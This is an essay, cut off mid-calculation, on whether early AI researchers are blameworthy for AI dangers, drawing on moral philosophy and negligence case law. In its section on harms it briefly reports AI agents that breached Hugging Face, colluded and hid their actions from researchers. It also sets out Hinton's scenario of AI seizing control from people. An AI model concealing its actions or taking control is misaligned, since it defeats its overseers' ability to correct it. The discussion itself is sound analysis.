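# Foreseeability and hindsight bias in blaming early AI researchers

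## What early AI researchers might be blamed for

Some of the scientists whose research made modern artificial intelligence possible now call the technology dangerous. Their warnings have started an argument over whether they should have foreseen the danger, and whether they are to blame if they did not. Much of the argument concerns Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In a Guardian interview with Robert Booth published on 3 November 2026, Hinton said that people might have been better off never developing AI. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* (2026) repeated the remark a day later, along with his view that governments may not regulate AI properly until there is a serious incident.

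Hinton had voiced regret before. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the New York Times that year that he regretted his life's work, though he has also denied any guilt and said that somebody else would have done it anyway. In November 2026 he was judging AI ex post, when he already knew part of the outcome. Blame usually depends on an ex ante judgment about what a person could have known and should have done before anyone knew the outcome. A person can therefore consistently regret that an invention exists and think that its inventor did nothing wrong.

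### What the researchers built

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. A training procedure gives it examples, measures its errors and adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") to reduce those errors, so nobody writes out the steps by which it recognises, say, a cat. "Deep learning" means doing this with many layers.

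In 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their part in making the method work. The achievements that ACM (2019) listed are general techniques, several steps away from any product:

- Hinton, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, showed in 1986 that backpropagation lets a network discover its own ways of representing data. The algorithm traces an error back through the layers to find which weights to change. In 2012 he and two students almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a prominent contest in recognising objects in photographs.
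- LeCun developed convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors all over an image, and in the late 1980s trained one on handwritten digits.
- Bengio's 2000 paper on language represented the meaning of each word as a long list of numbers. His group later introduced a form of "attention", by which a network picks out the parts of its input that matter most.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes attention as central to the transformer, the design that most leading models now use. These papers therefore did contribute to present-day AI, but so did the work of many other people along the way. ACM itself gave much of the credit for the field's later advances to powerful graphics chips and very large datasets.

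### Harms that have happened and harms that people fear

People who talk about "the dangers of AI" may mean misuse, social harm or loss of control, and the evidence for each is different.

Misuse is harm that a person does with a working system, and it is already common. The FBI has tracked a campaign since April 2025 in which criminals use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials and get at people's accounts and money. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes that case and the OECD's counts of AI incidents and hazards reported in the press. The OECD recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Software gathers and sorts these reports, so some of the rise may come from greater press attention, and the World Internet Conference warns against reading it as growth in actual events.

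Social harm comes from widespread, ordinary use of AI, without anyone intending it. The evidence for it is thinner. The World Internet Conference describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which an AI tutor that could give answers outright improved performance in practice sessions. After losing access to the tutor, the students who had used it scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never used AI tools. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries with high exposure to AI. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in how firms hire.

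Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's account of how this could happen without anyone intending harm. An AI system with a goal will work out subgoals, some of which may conflict with human interests. A moderately intelligent system told to reduce carbon dioxide might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A much more intelligent system would understand that its users did not want this, but it might still take control from them because that is an effective way to get things done.

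In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their instructions were to find a way to exploit a software flaw. By Hinton's account, they also learned to collaborate and hid what they were doing from the researchers. The breach is evidence that agents can escape the limits their makers set, but it falls far short of the end of humanity, the outcome that makes the argument about blame so heated.

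The pioneers themselves disagree about that outcome. Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% risk that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, quoted him on 20 November as seeing "a significant chance" of extermination that people could still prevent. LeCun holds the opposite view, as the title of Forlini (2026) states, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. A Korean press report from Seoul, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, gives his reasons. He argued that outside mathematics and software, current AI repeats knowledge people already have, and that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity. Michael I. Jordan, another founder of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan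 on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that AI already does harm but that extinction by 2030 is a fantasy.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's percentage as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and making no specific prediction (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang has a point, since there is no record of past cases from which anyone could calculate either Hinton's figure or LeCun's zero.

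Criminals have already used cloned voices for fraud, and one can ask whether early AI researchers should have foreseen it. Human extinction has not happened, so critics can at most say that the researchers helped create a risk of it, which may be a grave charge but is a different one from having caused a disaster.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a man plants a poplar beside his fence in 1990, and in 2020 a gale brings a limb down on his neighbour's parked car. Is the man who planted the tree responsible for the damage?

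The man who planted the tree is one of the causes, since without him there would have been no tree. So are the gale and the neighbour's choice of parking place. Blaming him also means saying he was at fault, because he knew of the danger or ought to have known, and could have acted differently. Legal liability depends on the law where he lives. Some laws make people pay for certain kinds of damage even when they weren't at fault, and plenty of blameworthy conduct breaks no law. If a second limb has begun to crack, whoever owns the garden has a duty to deal with it now, even if they bought it last year and never planted anything. Philosophers call this kind of duty forward-looking responsibility.

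In the case of AI, few people would deny that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are among the causes, since their contribution won them the Turing Award. Hinton and Bengio do not resist the idea that they have a duty to act now. Constantin reports that in October 2026 both signed a letter, with about 400 scientists, supporting a new international organisation that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a log of failures. Bengio has also founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI. These actions are not admissions of fault, because a person can take on a duty to repair something without having been at fault for it, as the new owner of the garden does. Moral blame remains in dispute, and the law is relevant mainly because courts have had to decide, case by case, what "foreseeable" means.

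### Four questions about foreseeability

A harm is foreseeable if a given person or kind of person could have anticipated it at a given date with the evidence then available. We therefore can't say whether a harm was foreseeable without specifying the person, the date, the kind of harm, and how probable it had to be.

In the poplar example, a schoolteacher who knows nothing about trees sees a pleasant sapling, while a tree surgeon sees a fast-growing species with brittle wood. The planter's actual foresight is what he himself believed, while reasonable foresight is what a competent and careful person in his position would have anticipated, whether or not he did. For AI, reasonable foresight depends a good deal on who we imagine that person to be, because a careful specialist in learning algorithms would have worried about different things than a careful reader of speculative writing about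 machine intelligence.

Blame also depends on when a decision was made. A man might own a thin young poplar in 1990 that by 2015 overhangs his neighbour's drive, with fungus growing where the big limb joins the trunk. If he ignores the fungus, he is at fault in a way that he was not in 1990. A research career likewise contains many decisions, and the evidence available in 1986 was different from the evidence available in 2012 or 2023. In a 2025 remark quoted by TechRadar, Hinton said that "10 years ago I didn't believe we'd get here."

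Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how it is described. Anyone can foresee that a tree might damage something, but hardly anyone could foresee that a particular limb would crush a particular car in a particular gale. Almost every harm is foreseeable if described broadly enough, and none is if described narrowly enough, so critics and defenders can each win the argument by choosing their description. The AI pioneers did foresee some kinds of harm. *Neural Net Worth*, a short 2019 news feature in Communications of the ACM about three of them, reported that Hinton worried about the misuse of autonomous weapons, and LeCun about governments that might track people and companies that might ignore bias in their algorithms. These concerns are about misuse and social harm, and the feature does not mention loss of control. That is only weak evidence that none of the three had thought of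 it, because a short news feature can't cover everything a person believes.

Most garden trees might drop a limb one day. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, it comes to about 3% over thirty years. Whether 3% should have stopped the man from planting the tree depends on how bad the damage might be and how easily he could have planted it somewhere else. Hinton relies on the same reasoning when he argues that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. But his earlier estimate concerned time more than probability. In an interview quoted by The Decoder, he said he had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". A distant danger can still be likely, but it leaves more time for precautions and makes it easier to suppose that somebody else will take them.

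### Judging after the event

Hindsight bias is the tendency to rate an outcome as having been more predictable once one knows that it happened. Psychologists have measured it in experiments on judgments of negligence. For example, after a tree limb falls on a neighbour's parked car, the neighbours look at old photographs and agree that the tree was always leaning. Moral luck is the apparent fact that people are judged partly for things outside their control, such as how their conduct turned out. If the car had been parked across the road that night, nobody would be discussing the character of the person who planted the tree.

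Hindsight can distort judgment about AI even though the largest outcome is still unknown, because everyone now knows that neural networks worked. That was far from obvious at the time. The network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, on which Hinton built, had 30 units and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers, according to the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024). Hopfield's computer could not handle a version with 100 units. Today's language models can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers. Hinton recalled in Communications of the ACM that when he began graduate work in 1972, "people thought I was just completely crazy to be working on neural nets."

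Other people's doubts excuse those people better than they excuse Hinton, who carried on because he did not share the doubts. Bengio recalled in the same article that neural networks had appealed to him as a way to "build intelligent machines". Researchers with that aim cannot easily claim that they never considered success possible. They can claim that they thought it was far off, and in 2019 Bengio did say that human-level AI might take a very long time. In September 2026, when AFP asked him about the industry's fears of losing control, he answered that "People like me have been expecting this for a long time", as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports. The two statements are compatible, since someone can expect something for years and still think it is far off. But the earlier statement is better evidence of what he believed in 2019, because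 he made it before he knew what would happen.

### Five answers

There are five main positions on what an early AI researcher should answer for.

1. Researchers are to blame only for dangers that they actually foresaw when they did the work.
2. They are also to blame for dangers that a reasonable researcher in their position would have foreseen, even if they themselves did not.
3. Where warnings were already in print, a researcher who never looked into them cannot use ignorance as an excuse.
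4. How things turn out matters in itself, so that the same research deserves more blame if it ends in catastrophe than if it ends well.
5. Individual blame is the wrong thing to argue about, because others would have made the same discoveries and because companies and governments decide what becomes of them.

Some of these views are compatible. A critic who blames researchers for neglecting published warnings may also think that a catastrophe would increase the blame. But anyone who blames researchers only for what they actually foresaw has to reject the standard of the reasonable researcher, and has to explain why not having thought about the danger should excuse someone.

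## Blame only for what the researcher foresaw

Hinton has defended himself by what he knew when he did the work. *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (CKPGToday, 2024) reports that he told a press conference in Stockholm in December 2024 that he had no "guilty regret", meaning regret for doing something he knew at the time he shouldn't do. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said. He also said that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses even the smartest people, was coming faster than he had expected, and that he wished he had thought about safety earlier. That wish is consistent with his defence, because "the same circumstances" include the same beliefs. Sun (2025), *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, reports that he told an interviewer a year later that he "wasn't very aware of the risks" when he was helping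 to develop AI.

The best argument for this standard is that people can act only on what they believe. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), the philosopher Gideon Rosen describes a man called Ed who walks onto private land without knowing it. Ed could have checked the boundaries at the municipal office, but nobody expects a walker to do that. Rosen then supposes that somebody has put a map of the boundaries in Ed's backpack without telling him. Ed could now learn the truth by opening his bag, but he still isn't at fault, because he has no reason to think the map is there. So being able to find something out easily is not enough to make a person blameworthy for not knowing it.

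Judging people by what they actually foresaw also gives some protection against hindsight bias, because later developments in AI can't change what Hinton believed in 1986 or 2015.

### How far off Hinton thought it was

Most of what we know about Hinton's earlier expectations comes from his own later recollections, and they vary. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman, an editor who profiled him for the New Yorker in 2023, said Hinton had once thought today's capabilities might be 100 years away, and so saw no reason to worry. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Hinton told CBS that year that "until quite recently" he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said he had always assumed that superintelligence was far off and that people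 could put off worrying until then.

An estimate from before Hinton changed his mind shows that he did hold the long timelines he now remembers. In 2015 he gave the keynote speech at a Royal Society conference in London, and a reporter heard him talking afterwards with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", then at least 55 years away, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). By December 2024 he thought there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within 4 to 19 years, or between 2028 and 2043.

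Hinton's claim that he was not very aware of the risks may well be true of the 1980s, but it is hard to accept for 2015, when he had been at Google for about two years. In the conversation that year, he told Bostrom that political systems would use AI "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." He also told the reporter that less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

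How much this counts against Hinton depends partly on how closely his foresight has to match the harm. Philosophers disagree about this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Some hold that people are to blame only for the specific kind of event they had in mind, while others think it is enough to have believed that somebody might get hurt. On the first view, Hinton's remark to Bostrom makes him answerable for governments that use AI to frighten their citizens, but not for criminals who clone voices or for human extinction.

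### The regress argument

Rosen and another philosopher, Michael Zimmerman, have argued that foreseeing a harm isn't enough for blame. The person must also have known, then or earlier, that they were doing wrong. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, lays out Rosen's version in ten steps and discusses one of Rosen's examples, a doctor who orders a transfusion of the wrong blood type because she is mistaken about her patient's. The reasoning, somewhat shortened, goes like this:

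1. The doctor acted from ignorance, so she is to blame for the harm only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. Nobody can choose what to believe at will. She is therefore to blame for her ignorance only if it came from something else she did or failed to do, such as not double-checking the chart.
3. She is to blame for not checking only if she knew at the time that she ought to check. If it slipped her mind, that was ignorance too, and we have to look for a still earlier fault, such as failing to arrange for a colleague to check her orders.
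4. This search can end in blame only if we reach a moment when she knew what she ought to do, all things considered, and did something else. Philosophers call this akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment.
5. Such moments are rare, and it is very hard to tell whether one ever took place.

Rosen concludes that we should suspend judgment about whether people are to blame, not that they are innocent. Zimmerman (2022) goes further and argues that people are to blame only if they knowingly did wrong at some point. The book opens with a tragedy to which many people have contributed without knowing it. In *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, a review of the book, Robichaud (2025) quotes Zimmerman calling the view "pretty radical". On this view, if most ignorance does not begin with a knowing wrong, a great many everyday judgments of blame are mistaken.

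The argument also covers people who know all the facts but don't realise that what they are doing is wrong. Rosen's example is an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters', because everyone he respects takes this for granted. Rosen thinks the father treats his daughters unfairly but isn't to blame, because he would have needed exceptional moral insight to see the unfairness.

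Hinton's definition of guilty regret is very close to Rosen's condition, since both require the person to have known that what they were doing was wrong. Suppose that a researcher in 1990 never considered whether people might lose control of AI. Rosen and Zimmerman would blame him only if at some point he knew he ought to look into the question but put it off.

### Objections to the premises

FitzPatrick calls the claim that we can never identify akrasia "the weakest link" in the argument. He says he often knows he shouldn't be eating a big bowl of ice cream while he is eating it. People also know they ought to check their car's brakes or the radon in their house, but gamble that it will probably be fine. Others can find out about such lapses when people admit to them or tried to hide what they were doing. Robison (2018), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, likewise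 grants Rosen that all blame goes back to akrasia but holds that we are sometimes justified in blaming people. For AI researchers, a private letter or a candid interview could settle whether they acted against their own better judgment.

FitzPatrick then makes the argument harder to answer. A defender can say that in many cases there was no moment of akrasia, rather than that we can't tell whether there was one. His example is Mr. Potter, the ruthless banker in *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his treatment of poor families is merely aggressive business. If Potter grew up with these values and never learned to question them, we may find no time in his life when he knew better.

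The third step is too demanding if it means that people must be thinking about the wrong as they do it. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds her the wrong food still seems to be at fault. Many philosophers therefore count people as aware of what they believe, even when they aren't thinking about it. On this view, a researcher who read a warning in 2005 and agreed with it was still aware of the danger in 2012, even if he thought only about error rates that year.

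James Montmarquet has challenged the second step. He argues that people directly control how carefully they form their beliefs, just as they can choose to whistle carefully, and so can be directly to blame for careless beliefs. Zimmerman replies that whistling is an action, whereas a belief is a state that may result from taking care. Zimmerman seems right about belief, but taking care is still something people do, so the question remains whether they can be to blame for carelessness they didn't notice.

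The first step causes the most trouble in the case of AI, because it treats people as either knowing or ignorant, when most researchers were unsure. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who suspects an action may be wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even if the uncertainty isn't their fault, because uncertainty about serious harm is a reason to hold back. If Guerrero is right, researchers who thought there was a real chance that AI would be disastrous, or that working on it was wrong, may be to blame even if they didn't know.

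### Researchers who stated the danger and carried on

Awkwardly, Guerrero's view exposes the researchers who took the danger seriously to the most blame. On this view, a researcher who never thought about human extinction is not to blame, but one who thought about it, said so publicly and continued his work may have been reckless, meaning that he knowingly took a substantial and unjustified risk.

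Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is one of the clearest cases. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* records that in 2011 Alexander Kruel began asking AI researchers and other experts about the dangers of AI. Legg told him there was a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Kruel asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction, Legg said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within about a year of human-level AI, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Kruel's question assumed that somebody had built the AI badly, and Legg did not say how likely that was, so his answer was not a forecast that AI had up to a 50% chance of killing everyone.

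Sam Altman was an investor, not one of the scientists who developed deep learning, but he went on to help found OpenAI. Early in 2015 he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He said many people agreed it would be very dangerous but assumed that it would never happen or was definitely very far off, and he called this "sloppy, dangerous thinking". He therefore can't offer Hinton's excuse about timing, although he did write that such machines were probably still "somewhat far away". He also wrote the post before OpenAI existed, as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence* points out. That June he said in an interview that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing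 in ‘AI Safety Research’*, reports that in the same interview Altman said he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety if he were president, and that he had recently invested in a company working on it, which makes the remark sound less like a confession of recklessness.

These statements show that both men were aware of a grave risk, but whether the risk was justified depends on their reasons for taking it. Legg's reason was that nobody yet knew how human-level AI would work, and it is hard to make something safe without knowing what it is. This is a good reason to do some research on AI, but a weaker reason to build the most capable system possible, because people can study a design without first building it at full strength. DeepMind did take some precautions. When Google bought it, DeepMind insisted that nobody use its work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board oversee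 the research as it came closer to its goal.

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they aimed to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity and to spread it as broadly and evenly as possible. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) criticised this plan within days. It imagines a cheap nuclear device that blows up half the world if anyone assembles it slightly wrong. To stop any one country from monopolising the device, the elites send instructions to every household, and within a week everyone is dead. If mistakes with AI would be that destructive, sharing it widely makes things worse, even if the motive is generous.

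Whether either man's reasons justified the risk depends on how his company changed the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 10% if a cautious company stays out of AI. If the company joins in and its good example lowers the chance to 9%, it was right to join, even though it now works on something with a 9% chance of disaster. If its rivals speed up to compete and the chance rises to 12%, it has made things worse with the same good intentions. Nobody had figures like these in 2011 or 2015, and nobody has them now. The evidence is therefore enough to say that Legg and Altman knowingly took part in something very dangerous, but not that they were reckless.

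Rosen and Zimmerman would be more lenient. Bjornsson, in *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, describes a museum visitor, Vera, who knows there may be a vase behind a door but thinks she is entitled to risk breaking it. She reasons that if the museum puts fragile things there, that is the museum's problem. Vera seems selfish and at fault, but she never acts against her own judgment, so if all blame comes from akrasia, she is to blame only if her selfish opinion came from an earlier wrong she knew about. The same would apply to anyone who sincerely thought that building AI was worth the risk.

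Of the three men, Hinton came closest to admitting akrasia, or acting against his own better judgment, when he skipped the usual arguments and said that discovery was too sweet. But he said this in casual conversation just before drinks, and someone driven by curiosity can also believe that the work is permissible.

Anyone who wants to blame researchers only for what they foresaw has to decide what they must have foreseen. If awareness of the risk is enough, people who speak openly about danger provide evidence against themselves, so a prudent researcher would keep quiet. If they must also have known they were doing wrong, almost everyone is excused, including people who persuaded themselves that whatever they wanted to do was fine. Awareness of the risk seems to me the better test, but a fair critic would also give researchers some credit for warning the rest of us.

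### Whether incuriosity pays

Critics of this standard say that if researchers are to blame only for dangers they recognised, their safest course is never to ask about any. FitzPatrick argues that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from vices such as arrogance, laziness and incuriosity, even if they don't see these as vices. In his example, Potter has had a good general education and has lived for years in the same town as people who challenge his outlook, so he has had every chance to learn better.

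Defenders can easily answer part of this objection. Someone who throws away a safety report to avoid learning its contents has knowingly done wrong, and Rosen and Zimmerman would blame him for what follows. Their standard excuses only people who sincerely saw nothing worth looking into.

Neil Levy defends the excuse for those people as well. He argues that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could decide to do by reasoning from their own beliefs. If a researcher honestly thinks that worries about superintelligence are silly, his beliefs give him no reason to spend a week reading about them. In *Culpable ignorance* (2016), a reply to an earlier paper by Robichaud, Levy argues that we can reasonably expect people to take a chance to improve their knowledge only when passing it up would be akratic, meaning against their own better judgment.

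Levy is right that the incurious researcher doesn't knowingly do wrong. But his test has the odd result that the more dismissive people are, the less anyone can expect of them. By that test, a researcher with a slight interest in safety who never gets round to reading about it may be to blame, while a colleague who laughs at the subject is not.

In his early notes, Rosen grants that when people entrust an expert with a high-stakes decision, they may fault the expert for not knowing something that was extremely difficult to find out. A professor who published a learning algorithm in 1986 was hardly in that position, since nobody had entrusted him with a decision about the future of humanity. The head of a laboratory that sets out to build human-level AI is much closer to it, and he can't excuse himself just by saying that he never thought of the danger.

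## Blame for what a reasonable researcher would have foreseen

In the 1830s a man called Menlove built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. Damp hay can heat up until it ignites, and over five weeks people warned him that the stack was dangerous. He said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment and should not be held responsible for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837) the judges rejected this argument and asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done.

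Under negligence law, people are negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken against a foreseeable risk, even if they never noticed the risk. A researcher who dismissed the idea of dangerous AI would not be excused because he was sincere. But anyone who uses this standard has to say what a reasonable researcher would have known, and how much he would have given up to avoid a small chance of harm. Judges have answered such questions in cases about cricket balls, tugboats and anaesthetics, and their answers are useful even to people who care only about moral blame.

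### How likely and what kind of harm

On 9 August 1947 a cricket ball hit Bessie Stone as she stood in the road outside her house in Cheetham Hill, Manchester. A batsman had sent it almost 100 yards, over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the cricket club had not been negligent. The club knew that balls sometimes reached the road, since about six had done so in 38 years. But Lord Porter said that for the club to be negligent, a reasonable person would also have to expect that somebody was likely to get hurt.

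Six balls in 38 years is about one every six years, so if one in 100 of them hit a passer-by, there would be an injury about once in 600 years. Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that the High Court reaffirmed the decision in November 2020, after a lower court had tried to treat a similar accident differently. Lord Reid, another of the 1951 judges, was much stricter about substantial risks. He said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating such a risk, they should not play there at all.

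The kind of harm matters as well. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and the fire that followed damaged the wharf and some ships. When the wharf's owners sued, the trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil had also clogged the owners' slipways, which anyone could have foreseen. Under an English decision of 1921, a careless person had to pay for all direct consequences, foreseeable or not, so the clogged slipways might have made the operators liable for the whole fire.

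In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), the Privy Council, a committee of judges in London that then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected that rule. It held that the damage must be of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. "After the event even a fool is wise," it wrote. By this reasoning, a researcher is not to blame for human extinction just because he should have foreseen that companies would use biased software. But critics only have to show that he could have predicted the general kind of disaster, not its exact details.

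The owners of the damaged ships sued separately over the same fire and won. On the evidence in their case, the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have known that it might catch fire, although the chance was very small. In the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person neglects a small but real risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The engineer had no such reason, because discharging the oil was a crime and a waste of money, and stopping it would have cost nothing.

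The two judgments rested on different evidence about the same oil. The wharf's owners had let their own men weld near it, so it would have been awkward for them to argue that everybody knew it could burn. They insisted that the ship must have spilled petrol. The shipowners did not have that difficulty and could bring better evidence. Even after a full trial, whether something was foreseeable can depend on who had an interest in proving it. Arguments about AI pioneers have the same weakness, and nobody has cross-examined the pioneers or their critics.

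### Judging by the knowledge of the time

Minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield on 13 October 1947 left two men paralysed from the waist down. The hospital kept glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, so that the needle would not pick up germs from the glass. Phenol had seeped into two of the ampoules. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol would be very dangerous in the spine, and he inspected every ampoule for cracks. He did not know that glass can have cracks too fine to see. A British textbook first warned of this danger in 1951.

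In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), all three Court of Appeal judges found that nobody had been negligent. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," said Lord Justice Denning. He added that a hospital that carried on in the same way after a textbook had warned of the danger could not complain if a court found it negligent. The rule that people should be judged by what they could reasonably have known at the time also protects an AI researcher who published in 1986, although experiments suggest that people find it hard to follow.

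Dr Graham could easily have prevented the accident by telling a nurse to put a strong dye in the phenol, so that he would see at once if it had leaked. Some hospitals already used a dye. The judges still excused him, because he had never heard of the precaution and did not know about the danger it guarded against.

The owner of two American tugboats was less successful with a similar excuse. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were each towing three barges of coal from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe harbour in fair weather, ran into a gale off New Jersey and lost a barge each. Four other tows had gone into the harbour, and some of their masters had received radio forecasts that made them cautious. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had no working radios. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios.

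In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York held tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though the trade had not generally adopted them. He wrote that in most cases reasonable care is common care, but that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A good radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave a tug its only possible warning of weather beyond the horizon.

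In both cases some people had taken a cheap precaution that the defendant hadn't. Everyone who tows barges knows about storms, but British anaesthetists in 1947 did not know about invisible cracks. Common practice is therefore a good excuse for missing a danger that one's profession hasn't discovered, but a much worse one for doing nothing about a danger that everybody knows.

AI researchers faced dangers of both sorts. Any of them could have known that governments and criminals misuse powerful technology, and a researcher who ignored this isn't excused because his colleagues ignored it too. Loss of control is harder to classify. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned about it in print by 1960, so it was not unknown in the way that the invisible cracks were. But nobody had seen it happen, and most researchers regarded it as speculation.

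### Knowledge that a company could have reached

European product law holds producers to a stricter standard of knowledge. Under a 1985 directive, a producer pays for the damage that a defective product causes even if it took every care. It can avoid liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which lawyers call the development-risk defence. Arbour (2014), in *Portrait of Development Risk as a Young Defence*, distinguishes this defence, which depends on what knowledge existed, from the "state-of-the-art" defence in American law, which depends on what the producer could have foreseen.

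When Britain wrote the defence into its own law, it based the test on what "a producer of products of the same description" might have discovered. The European Commission sued, arguing that this let ordinary producers set the standard. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case because there was no evidence that British courts would misapply the law. But the court said the test covers the most advanced knowledge in any industry, whether or not the producer had heard of it, as long as that knowledge was accessible.

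Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, illustrated accessibility with two imaginary studies. One is published in English by an American researcher in an international journal, and the other in Chinese by an academic in Manchuria, in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. Tesauro thought it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about the Manchurian study. He also thought that once a single scientist has described a danger in an accessible publication, producers can no longer call it unforeseeable, even if every other scientist disagrees.

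By that standard AI researchers would be to blame, since the early warnings about AI were in English and easy to find. But the standard is meant for companies that sell products. One reason to make a company pay without fault is that it can insure itself against an unlikely defect and add the cost to its prices, which a professor who publishes a theorem can't do. Somebody also predicts disaster from almost every new technology, so a researcher who had to treat each lone prediction as established knowledge would have to give up research.

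English judges soon had to decide whether the defence covered a known danger that nobody could detect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), which legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reprints in part, 114 people claimed compensation for hepatitis C caught from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donors carried the virus, but for part of the period it had no test to show which bags were infected. The judge held the service liable because the defence does not cover a risk that the producer knows about. An AI company that knows its systems sometimes do harmful things could hardly defend itself by saying it couldn't predict which conversation would go wrong.

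Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules for products that companies put on the European market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the development-risk defence but makes it harder to use. The producer must now show that nobody could have discovered the defect at release or later while the product was still under the producer's control, which matters for software that a company keeps updating. Countries that already refuse the defence, such as Finland and Luxembourg, may continue to do so. Others may remove it for particular kinds of product if this is proportionate and serves the public interest.

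The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. But its preamble excludes mere information and source code, and the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company that sells an AI system may therefore have to pay for a defect, but a scientist who publishes a learning algorithm has not sold a product.

### The Hand formula

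Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later put his idea of reasonable care into algebra. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with a cargo of flour, while the man who was supposed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand wrote that its owner was careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss if it happens. He decided that it was fair to expect the owner to have somebody on board during working hours.

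Suppose that delaying a research paper would cost $1 million and that the feared disaster would cost $10 trillion. Dividing B by L gives the probability at which the two sides are equal:

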